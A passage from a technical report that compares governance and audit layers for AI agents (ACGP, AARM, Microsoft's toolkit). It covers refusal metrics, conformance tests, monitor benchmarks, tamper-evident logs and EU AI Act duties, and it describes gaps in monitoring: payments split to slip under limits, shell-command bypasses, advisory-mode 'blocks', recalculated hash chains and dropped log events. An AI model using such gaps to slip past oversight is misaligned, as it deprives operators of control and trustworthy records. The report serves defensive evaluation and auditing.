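Refusal rates are also hard to compare because they depend on what the agent does after a refusal. Suppose four layers each govern an agent that has 1,000 actions to carry out, and every fiftieth action breaks a rule.

| After a refusal | Refusals | Proposals | Refusal rate | Actions never carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves on | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 |
| It retries twice, and the layer refuses both times | 60 | 1,040 | 5.8% | 20 |
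| It corrects the action, and the layer allows it | 20 | 1,020 | 2.0% | 0 |
| The layer halts the agent | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 951 |

The first two layers prevent the same 20 actions, but the second appears almost three times as strict. Three of the layers report 2.0%, although one of them lets the agent finish all its work and another stops it after 49 completed actions.

Companies can avoid this by giving each intended action, such as the payment of one invoice, an identifier that stays the same across retries. They can then report how many intended actions the layer refused at first, how many it never allowed and how many attempts each one took. They also need to report separately how much work each halt left undone.

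ACGP requires conforming software to export its intervention counts in a standard format. Its sample report covers one hour and contains 1,200 "ok" decisions, 43 nudges, 7 escalations, 3 blocks and no halts, with 18 flags attached to these decisions. If only blocks count as refusals, the refusal rate is 0.2%. If the nudges made the agent resubmit its actions and so count too, the rate is 3.7%. The required fields don't show whether the software was in passive mode or which entries are repeated attempts at the same action, so the three blocks could be one invoice refused three times or, in passive mode, three payments that went through.

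### Identical verdicts in ACS

A conformance test gives an implementation a fixed input and compares its output with what the specification requires. Microsoft runs shared test cases to check that the .NET and Rust versions of ACS return identical verdicts for the same snapshots. It also gives an example in which Python and Node programs load the same manifest and both block an email to someone outside the company.

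The Python and Node versions load the same core software, so their agreement is weak evidence that the specification is clear. If that core implemented a rule incorrectly, both would return the same wrong verdict. Shared tests are more informative when separate teams write the implementations from the specification alone.

Even then, these tests only cover the step from a finished snapshot to a verdict, so they cannot detect a host that leaves the day's earlier payments out of its snapshot or ignores the verdict.

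Microsoft's tests for the wider toolkit cover more of the system. Nine test files correspond to nine specifications, and each test's name includes the section it checks, so a failure points to a particular requirement. There are three levels:

- **Baseline** covers policy evaluation and audit records. It requires the layer to intercept every tool call and to deny the action if evaluation fails.
- **Standard** adds four specifications, including those on agent identity and connections to tools.
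- **Advanced** adds three more, and requires secure hardware to hold the agent's signing key.

Those claiming conformance run the tests themselves and link to the results. Microsoft's own list of conforming software places the toolkit's .NET version at Standard, which covers six specifications, but lists tests for only two. The TypeScript version is also at Standard, with tests listed for three. Neither entry includes the audit tests that even Baseline requires. The missing tests may exist elsewhere, but the level alone does not establish that the software passed them, so a buyer should open the linked results.

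### Fixed scores in ACGP

Each ACGP test vector is a file that contains an input and the expected result. Numerical results must match within 0.0001, and an implementation must pass every test in the Standard suite to claim conformance. A company may run the suite itself or ask a third party to do so.

One example in the specification has an arithmetic error. It supplies five quality scores and their weights and expects a total of 0.8825. The correct sum is:

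`0.25 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.89 = 0.8860`

The difference is 35 times the permitted tolerance, so software that calculated the total correctly would fail. The test files are separate from the specification and may have the right number. A buyer should check them before rejecting a product over this test.

The vectors supply fixed scores because language models do not score consistently. ACGP requires two products to reach the same decision only when their scorers are deterministic. With other scorers, two conforming products could reach different decisions about the same invoice. Each product has to record the model, its version and its raw output in those cases so that someone can explain a difference.

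Some vectors also don't test enforcement, the step most likely to go wrong. In a test of whether a tripwire overrides a good quality score, the input already states that the tripwire has fired, and the expected output is the word "halt". Software could pass by returning that word and still let the agent continue. Other required tests do cover enforcement, including whether the software saves a pending escalation and fails closed when it cannot enforce a decision safely.

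The Standard suite has no general test for an evaluation that takes too long, because ACGP leaves that behaviour to an unfinished extension. The fail-closed rule still covers tripwires, but a buyer has to test slow scorers separately.

### Numbered requirements in AARM

AARM lists functions that a product must have. Requirements R1 to R6 are compulsory and make up the Core level:

- **R1:** Intercept actions before they run.
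- **R2:** Keep track of the session's context.
- **R3:** Evaluate actions against policy and the user's intent.
- **R4:** Support the five decisions.
- **R5:** Produce records that reveal tampering.
- **R6:** Tie each action to an identity.

The Extended level adds R7 to R9, which cover drift from the original request, export of monitoring data and narrow permissions.

To test R1, Errico proposes configuring a rule that denies an action, submitting a matching action, and checking that it does not run and that the system records the denial. The tester then repeats these steps with a deferral. This is better evidence of enforcement than a returned word such as "deny", because the tester looks for the action's effect. The test can't show that the layer intercepts every action, since the agent may have a route to the bank that the tester didn't try.

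AARM's text is unclear on this point. Its online edition states that no action may bypass the control layer, but Errico's paper also accepts products built into the agent's code, and these products miss calls made through code that lacks the necessary checks. The paper is also inconsistent about failures. R1 prohibits a mode that fails open and bypasses policy evaluation, but under the paper's description of those same products, a company can configure them to fail open.

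The number of decisions also varies. In the Cloud Security Alliance's introduction to AARM on GitHub, the overview and the description of the policy engine list four: allow, deny, modify and require approval. R4, later in the same document, lists five, including `DEFER`, so a product built from the overview would fail R4. In R6, the online edition ties each record to an agent's identity, while the GitHub version also lists the human user, the service account, the session and the permissions. A contract that requires "AARM Core" should identify the text it relies on.

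Under AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, applicants complete a testing protocol, run the product in production with real agents and submit evidence. A report can take up to 14 days. Production use and an outside review make a claim of conformance more credible than a self-run test would. But AARM does not require two products to return the same decision for the same payment, so both could conform and still disagree about the invoice.

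### Why published results don't make a ranking

Published detection rates cannot show which layer works best, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues report one of the highest rates for their framework, MI9. They compared it on 1,033 synthetic scenarios with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and LangSmith, a product for tracing language-model applications, each paired with Open Policy Agent to evaluate the rules.

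| System | Violations detected | Types of violation detected | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 94.41% | 57.8% |
| OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 84.44% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith and Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 60.46% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked fewer than three in five. The blocking rate matters more for the accounts department, because detection alone does not stop a payment. The paper gives MI9's lead over OpenTelemetry as 5.55 percentage points, although the detection rates it reports differ by 5.83.

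The comparison also depends heavily on language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Flash calculated the results from those logs. The scores may therefore partly reflect Gemini's predictions of how each system would behave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in live use.

The two baselines also did not use records of an agent's reasoning, such as a change of goal. Wang and colleagues believe most violations begin there. Some of MI9's lead probably comes from using these records, so the test does not establish that its rules are better.

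Other results count different events altogether.

| Result | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 99.81% | Violations detected, whether or not the system stopped them | Business scenarios written by a language model |
| Qin and colleagues: 61.3% | Violations that arose while an action was running | Simulated robots |
| Bhadane and colleagues: 15 of 15 | Approvals that had become outdated | Hand-written sequences of events |

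A monitor that catches 61.3% of violations while a robot is moving may be better than one that catches 99.81% of violations described in a written log, because the robot's monitor has a harder task.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% with a monitor, with no violations in the monitored runs. A 93% compliance rate and zero violations are consistent only if "compliance" includes something besides avoiding violations, such as completing the task. A fair ranking would require testing every layer with the same rules and proposed actions, then counting the violations each one prevented and the legitimate work it blocked.

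### The dispute over a common standard

A shared vocabulary would make such comparisons easier. According to AARM's website, security teams previously had no consistent way to evaluate products, and builders had no common benchmark. Errico argues that vendors have little reason to let customers connect their own governance layers unless customers demand it, but customers can't write that demand into a contract without a standard to cite. He wants to set the requirements before the market settles on proprietary designs.

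Microsoft makes a more practical argument. Each agent framework has its own way to attach checks, so a company that uses several frameworks has to rewrite the same policy for each, and its security team has no single place to inspect the rules.

Resilient Cyber argues that the field is ready, because the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents independently adopted checks that run before an action. This is good evidence that they agree on where to put a check, but weaker evidence that they agree on what should happen afterwards, where the vocabularies differ most.

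A full standard may be premature. AARM does not define a message format, so two conforming products may be unable to exchange a decision. Errico plans a second version with requirements for agents that work together, a case that already causes problems for payment limits. A standard adopted now could lock in definitions that later need to change. This objection is weaker against a short list of words with defined effects, because developers could add words without changing the existing ones.

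Standards can also favour the companies that help write them. AARM's working group reviews applications for conformance, and Resilient Cyber, which calls AARM the strongest candidate for a common standard, is written by one of AARM's co-leads. The label already has marketing value. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI agents, announced its conformance on 3 August and claimed that fewer than ten platforms worldwide had achieved it. Applicants must also have a product in production, which makes conformance harder for new companies and research groups. None of this shows that the working group has treated an applicant unfairly, but a buyer should ask who reviewed a claim and whether they compete with the applicant.

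Some technical requirements exclude whole types of product. Vanta notes that software that enforces rules only in the operating system's kernel cannot conform to AARM by itself. The exclusion is reasonable because such software can detect a connection to the bank but not which invoice the agent is paying. Yet Errico rates it as harder to bypass than any of his other designs. A buyer who considered only conforming products could miss a useful second barrier, such as one that blocks every connection to the bank except those made through the governance layer.

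Two implementations can use the same word for different behaviour. Microsoft's toolkit and AARM both use `DEFER`, but the toolkit's table of legal requirements links `STEP_UP` and `DEFER` to human approval. If a supplier's record is slow to load, one product might wait for it while the other asks a manager to approve the action. Both would log `DEFER`, so an auditor would have less reason to investigate than if the words had differed.

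### Comparing what reaches the bank

A company can avoid much of this dispute by specifying effects and testing for them. It connects each layer to the same simulated bank and replaces the model with a script, so every layer receives identical requests. Each test starts with a day's total of $41,000 and no manager approvals.

| What the script does | Required result at the simulated bank |
|---|---|
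| Proposes the $12,400 invoice | No payment arrives |
| Proposes the same invoice as two payments of $6,200 | No payment arrives |
| Proposes a $9,000 invoice from a registered supplier | One payment of $9,000 arrives |
| Proposes paying a sanctioned supplier, then pays another supplier $300 | No payment arrives, because the first request should halt the agent |
| Proposes a $5,000 invoice while the database that holds the day's total is offline | No payment arrives |
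| Tries to pay a $500 invoice through a shell command | No payment arrives |

The tests include the $9,000 payment because a layer that blocked everything would pass all the others. The payment also checks that the layer allows a total of exactly $50,000. The shell command tests one way around the layer, and the company should add tests for any others it knows of, such as a second set of bank credentials.

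These tests don't depend on whether a product calls its response "deny", "block" or `DEFER`. They also examine the host, because a host that ignores a correct verdict would still let the money through.

A script cannot show how a model responds to a refusal, so the company should also run the real agent many times with each layer and record how often it retries, splits an invoice or abandons a payment it could have corrected.

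## Auditing what an agent was permitted to do

If a log marks a $12,400 payment "block", an auditor knows that the governance layer decided to stop it. The auditor still has to find out whether the money stayed in the company's account, which rules applied at the time, and whether those rules matched what the company wanted.

### Four separate questions

| Question | Where the auditor looks | Answer for the accounts-payable agent |
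|---|---|---|
| What was the agent able to do? | Bank credentials, network routes and installed tools | Send any amount to any account, because its credential has no cap |
| What did the rules permit? | The policy in force at that moment | Spend up to $9,000 more that day |
| What did the operators intend? | The written house rules, the task and the reasons for granting access | Pay genuine invoices from registered suppliers |
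| What did the agent do? | The bank's statement | Make payments totalling $41,000 |

An agent can often do far more than anyone intended. Errico gives the example of a scheduling tool that needs only calendar access but holds administrator rights over a company's whole Google Workspace, including its email and files. The logs would not reveal this, because unused access leaves no entry, so an auditor has to test the credential itself. AARM recommends submitting a request to read data and checking that the credential issued for it cannot write.

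The rules can also permit more than the operators intended. In another of Errico's examples, a user asks an agent for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reads the client's record and emails, finds a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for more about the competitor and ends up reading confidential strategy documents. If the access rules allow every step, the log contains no violation. An auditor can recognise the problem only if the log also contains the user's original request.

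The accounts department's configuration could have a similar gap. Suppose the finance director meant the $50,000 daily limit to cover all agents together, but a developer applied it to each agent separately. One agent pays $41,000, and another pays the $12,400 invoice with a manager's approval. The configured rules permit both payments, but they total $53,400, which exceeds the limit the director intended. To find this gap, the auditor needs to compare the configuration with a dated, plain-language statement of the rule that names the person responsible for it.

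### A logged "block" is not proof

If the layer was in advisory mode, the log can show "block" for a payment the supplier has already received. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that many companies have a similar weakness. They can score risks and detect anomalies, it says, but their workflows continue because nothing in the live path enforces the result. The article predicts that auditors will ask whether enforcement existed when the decision was made.

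Some record formats make it hard to tell what an agent was permitted to do. ACGP's evaluation record requires an `intervention` field but has no field for the mode or for what happened at the bank. Its `runtime_posture` field reflects only the agent's trust debt, so "normal" can appear in either mode.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a 1.0 draft for the Agent Governance Toolkit, defines an optional `outcome` field that defaults to "success". If a developer never sets the field, the entry for a blocked payment contains "success", which could mean either that the block worked or that the payment went through. The field should start as "unknown" and change only when the bank's response arrives or the host confirms that it never sent the payment.

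### The record for the $12,400 payment

Suppose the agent proposes the invoice on Monday afternoon, after paying out $41,000, and again on Tuesday morning before it has paid anything. The company's records could look like this:

| Field | Monday, 3:10 p.m. | Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $12,400 to the account ending 4471 for invoice 2087 | The same |
| Agent identity | `ap-agent-01`, using bank credential `payments-2` | The same |
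| Rules | House rules, version 7, digest `9c41…` | The same |
| Context | $41,000 paid today; account number from the supplier register | $0 paid today; account number from the supplier register |
| Verdicts | Approval rule: escalate. Daily limit: deny. Combined: deny | Approval rule: escalate. Daily limit: allow. Combined: escalate |
| Intervention | Blocked, in enforcing mode | Held for approval, in enforcing mode |
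| Approver | None asked | Finance manager, staff number 318, at 10:12 |
| Outcome | Host sent no payment | Bank confirmed $12,400 at 10:13, reference 55810 |

The digest is a fingerprint of the rules, so any change to their text produces a different one.

To reconstruct Monday's decision, the auditor retrieves version 7 of the rules, calculates its digest and confirms that it matches. The payment would have brought the day's total to $53,400, so the daily limit returns "deny". The payment is also above $10,000, so the approval rule returns "escalate". Under strictest-wins, the combined verdict is "deny", as recorded. The auditor then checks the bank's statement to confirm that no such payment left on Monday.

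Tuesday's total is only $12,400, so the payment is within the daily limit and the approval rule requires a person to approve it. The auditor checks that employee 318 was a finance manager that day, that the approval came before the payment, and that the bank's reference is genuine.

If the record omits a field, the auditor may be unable to check the decision. Without Monday's total of $41,000, the auditor could not tell whether the denial was correct. The auditor also needs the digest to detect whether somebody has since edited the rules but still called them version 7.

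The record also has to include the exact action. In one of ACGP's sample traces, an agent calls `approve_invoice` with only an invoice number. An auditor would have to look up the amount in the accounts, where someone may have changed it since.

The host or the operator should supply the agent's identity, as ACGP requires, because a model could otherwise write another agent's name. AARM also requires the identities of the service account and the person the agent is working for. These identities matter when several agents share one bank credential, because the bank's statement does not show which agent used it.

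### Three record formats compared

Microsoft's toolkit has two formats for audit entries. The table covers the format that links entries in a hash chain, which reveals later changes to the log.

| Field | ACGP evaluation record | AARM receipt | Microsoft audit entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | In a linked trace, where parameters are optional | Tool, operation and parameters | Action name; a hash of the arguments is optional |
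| Agent identity | In the linked trace | Agent, service account and person | Agent |
| Rules | Policy identifier; digest recommended | The policy that matched | Matching rule and policy version, both optional |
| Context | In the linked trace | Everything accumulated in the session | Optional |
| Decision | Required | Required, with a reason | Optional |
| Approver | No field | Required when someone decides | Optional |
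| Outcome | No field | Required | Optional |

AARM's receipt comes closest to recording what an auditor needs. Its main gap is that it names the policy that matched but need not include that policy's version or digest. If a company raised its daily limit and kept the policy's name, it could not show from the receipt alone which limit had applied.

Because the receipt must include the outcome, the software cannot complete it until the bank answers. If the software crashes just after sending the payment, there may be no receipt. A company can avoid this by saving one record before the payment and another afterwards, both with the same identifier.

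An ACGP evaluation record can leave out the reason for a denial. It must list the agent's quality scores and any tripwires that fired, but it has no required field for ordinary rule checks. If a daily limit is an ordinary check and it blocks an action, the record could contain "block", an empty list of tripwires and a low risk score. ACGP also stores a separate intervention record, so a buyer should check whether that record names the rule, the approver and the outcome.

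Microsoft's format has four decision values: allow, deny, escalate and warn. None covers a changed or deferred action, although the toolkit's conformance guide requires both, so a developer would have to describe them in another field.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a recorded evaluation again to see whether it produces the same result. For a fixed rule, the auditor needs the stored input, the exact policy and the same version of the evaluation software. The input has to include anything that changes over time, such as the date and the day's total.

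Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. One of ACGP's sample records contains five quality scores with their weights, a total quality of 0.8035 and the decision "ok". The scores and weights actually give:

`0.25 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.15 × 0.87 = 0.7240`

The risk is therefore 0.2760 instead of the recorded 0.1965. The sample agent is at GT-2, where the limit for "ok" is 0.25, so the decision should have been "nudge". An auditor could find this error without the original software because the record includes every score and weight.

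A language model that acts as a judge is harder to replay. Suppose a judge gave Tuesday's invoice a risk score of 0.22, within the limit of 0.25, but gives it 0.31 when the auditor reruns the judge a year later. The difference doesn't show that anybody falsified the first score. A rerun may also be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model.

The record therefore has to keep the judge's prompt as well as its score, raw output and model version. The recorded score of 0.22 is below 0.25, which confirms that the layer followed its rule but not that the judge assessed the invoice well. If the model is still available, an auditor can rerun it twenty times with the same prompt. Scores ranging from 0.15 to 0.35 would suggest that the original result depended largely on chance.

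Replay also requires the old policies, including any they inherit from. An ACGP department policy can name its parent by version, but recording the parent's digest is optional. If somebody edits the parent without changing its version, the department's rules change while the department's own file stays the same. A digest of the merged policy would reveal the change, but ACGP recommends storing one and does not require it.

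Microsoft's toolkit can assemble a record, called a Decision Bill of Materials, after an agent makes a decision. It searches for events close to the decision (by default, within five seconds on either side), then adds the agent's trust score, the policies in force and technical traces. With that default, a search around Tuesday's request at 10:00 would miss the manager's approval at 10:12.

The toolkit also scores each reconstruction for completeness by checking for five items: the agent's identity, its trust score, the rules evaluated, the type of action and the decision. A reconstruction can therefore get the maximum score even if it lacks the amount, the approver or the bank's response. Each item has a label showing whether the software observed or inferred it, and an auditor should read these labels before relying on the score.

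### Hash chains and signatures

A hash is a digest of a record. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so a change to one entry affects all the later ones. ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls* (2026) uses this formula, in which the payload is the record itself:

`chain hash = SHA-256(entry ID + sequence number + payload hash + previous chain hash)`

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean that the software joins the values. If somebody changes Monday's total from $41,000 to $31,000, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to the next entry.

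Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash too. To detect that, the company needs a copy of a recent hash stored where that person cannot change it, such as with an outside auditor. ACGP makes publishing hashes optional. The current preview of Microsoft's toolkit does not send them anywhere and marks them as "local".

A digital signature protects each record separately. The software signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the content is unchanged. AARM requires signed receipts but leaves chaining them to future work, so if a whole receipt were deleted, the signatures on the others would still be valid.

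| Change to the log | Signed receipts | Hash chain stored locally | Hash chain with an outside copy of a recent hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry | Visible, unless they have the private key | Visible, unless they recalculate the later hashes | Visible |
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle | Not visible | Visible, unless they recalculate the later hashes | Visible |
| Someone deletes the latest ten entries | Not visible | Not visible | Visible, if the copy is newer than those entries |
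| The software never logs a payment | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

A hash chain protects only the fields its hashes cover. In Microsoft's draft, the hashes cover the action, the data field and the outcome, but not the approver, the policy version or the hash of the arguments. Someone could replace the approver's name and the chain would still pass verification. Microsoft warns against relying on the uncovered fields to detect tampering and plans to cover them in version 1.1.

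The hash also does not cover the policy decision or the matching rule, and Microsoft does not list them among the planned additions. For now, a company could copy the decision, rule and approver into the data field, which the hash does cover.

Hash chains are "tamper-evident", meaning they can reveal changes but do not prevent them. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* uses both this term and "tamper-proof", which overstates the protection. A contract should use "tamper-evident" and specify which fields it applies to.

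### Actions missing from the log

An action can be missing from the audit record because it never passed through the governance layer. According to Errico, a gateway that checks standard tool calls does not cover direct web requests, raw database connections, local files or shell commands. A payment made by one of these routes would have no entry in the chain, yet the chain would still be valid.

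Logging can also fail while the agent continues to work. Microsoft's draft does not allow logging to delay decisions. Its event processor holds up to 1,024 events in a queue by default and discards the oldest when the queue is full. If a company's agents produced 600 events a minute, a storage failure would fill the queue in less than two minutes. The draft requires the software to count discarded events but only recommends reporting the count.

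ACGP requires a durable buffer for records that the company must not lose. When the main storage fails, the software has to save new records there, keep their order and retry until it has stored them. For payments, the host should also stop sending money when the buffer is full.

The best test for missing log entries uses a source outside the agent's control. For example, an auditor can match every payment on the bank's statement to a decision record. If the statement contains 31 payments and the log only 30, one payment either bypassed the log or lost its record. The auditor should also check for the reverse error, a payment that the log records as completed but that does not appear on the statement.

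### The privacy cost of a full record

Replay prolongs the privacy risk of full snapshots, because the company may keep the context for years. AARM's receipts also multiply the copies, since each must contain the context accumulated up to that decision. In a session of 100 actions that each add one document, the receipts would contain 4,950 document copies. Storing each document once and putting its hash in the receipts would avoid this duplication.

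Some log formats store only hashes of sensitive content. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft format for agents' logs, proposes this for inputs and outputs. An auditor can then check a saved invoice, for example, against its hash. But if the company has lost the invoice, the auditor cannot recover it from the hash or replay the agent's decision.

ACGP describes a way to delete personal data without breaking the chain. The software encrypts each record and calculates the hash from the encrypted version. To erase a freelancer's bank details, the company destroys the encryption key, which makes the record unreadable but leaves the hashes unchanged. The company can erase one person's data separately only if that person's records have their own key. If one key protects a whole month of records, destroying it erases them all.

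Auditors have to accept entries whose keys the company has destroyed, although they can no longer reconstruct the decisions recorded in them. Somebody could destroy a key to hide a bad decision. ACGP's sample deletion note contains a time and a reason but not the name of the person responsible, so the auditor should also check the log of key operations that ACGP requires.

For the $12,400 payment, the company could keep the amount, rule version, daily total, verdicts and approver in one record. It could encrypt the more sensitive material, such as the invoice and any emails, separately and delete it sooner. An auditor could still recheck the payment against both house rules after that material was deleted.

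### Legal duties

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Sharif's draft still gives the original date of August 2026.

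The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall in this group, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably would not, even if both used the same governance layer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that companies should choose what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. A vendor's claim that its log "meets Article 12" therefore means little without that assessment.

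The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. They also need to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Records of how often reviewers reject requests, and how long they take to decide, can help a company detect this bias.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (the European Commission's *Article 26*). If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Providers have the same six-month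 minimum for keeping logs (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

ACGP's Standard profile falls short of this minimum because it keeps traces and evaluation records for only 90 days. It keeps intervention records for a year, so after 90 days an auditor could see that an action was blocked but not what the action was or how it was evaluated. A deployer of a high-risk system would need to keep the traces and evaluation records for longer.

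People disagree about how detailed the evidence must be. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a debate on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that overseeing agents requires evidence for each action. He promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces such evidence. Remy Wehrung replies that the first question is why the agent received its permissions, and that regulators do not examine every keystroke at a bank. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to people for review.

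Article 12 requires records of relevant events but does not define an event as a single tool call, so it does not settle the dispute. Still, recording each payment is a modest requirement for an agent that moves money. Answering Wehrung's question requires different evidence, such as a document explaining why the agent may both change suppliers' bank details and pay them.

On 1 May 2026, two US agencies, CISA (2026) and the National Security Agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about AI agents.

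According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance lists reduced accountability among the risks and advises organisations to start with lower-risk tasks. An accounts department, for example, could start its agent on small invoices from long-standing suppliers and match every payment to the agent's decision record. It could raise the agent's limits once the records had matched the bank statements for several months.
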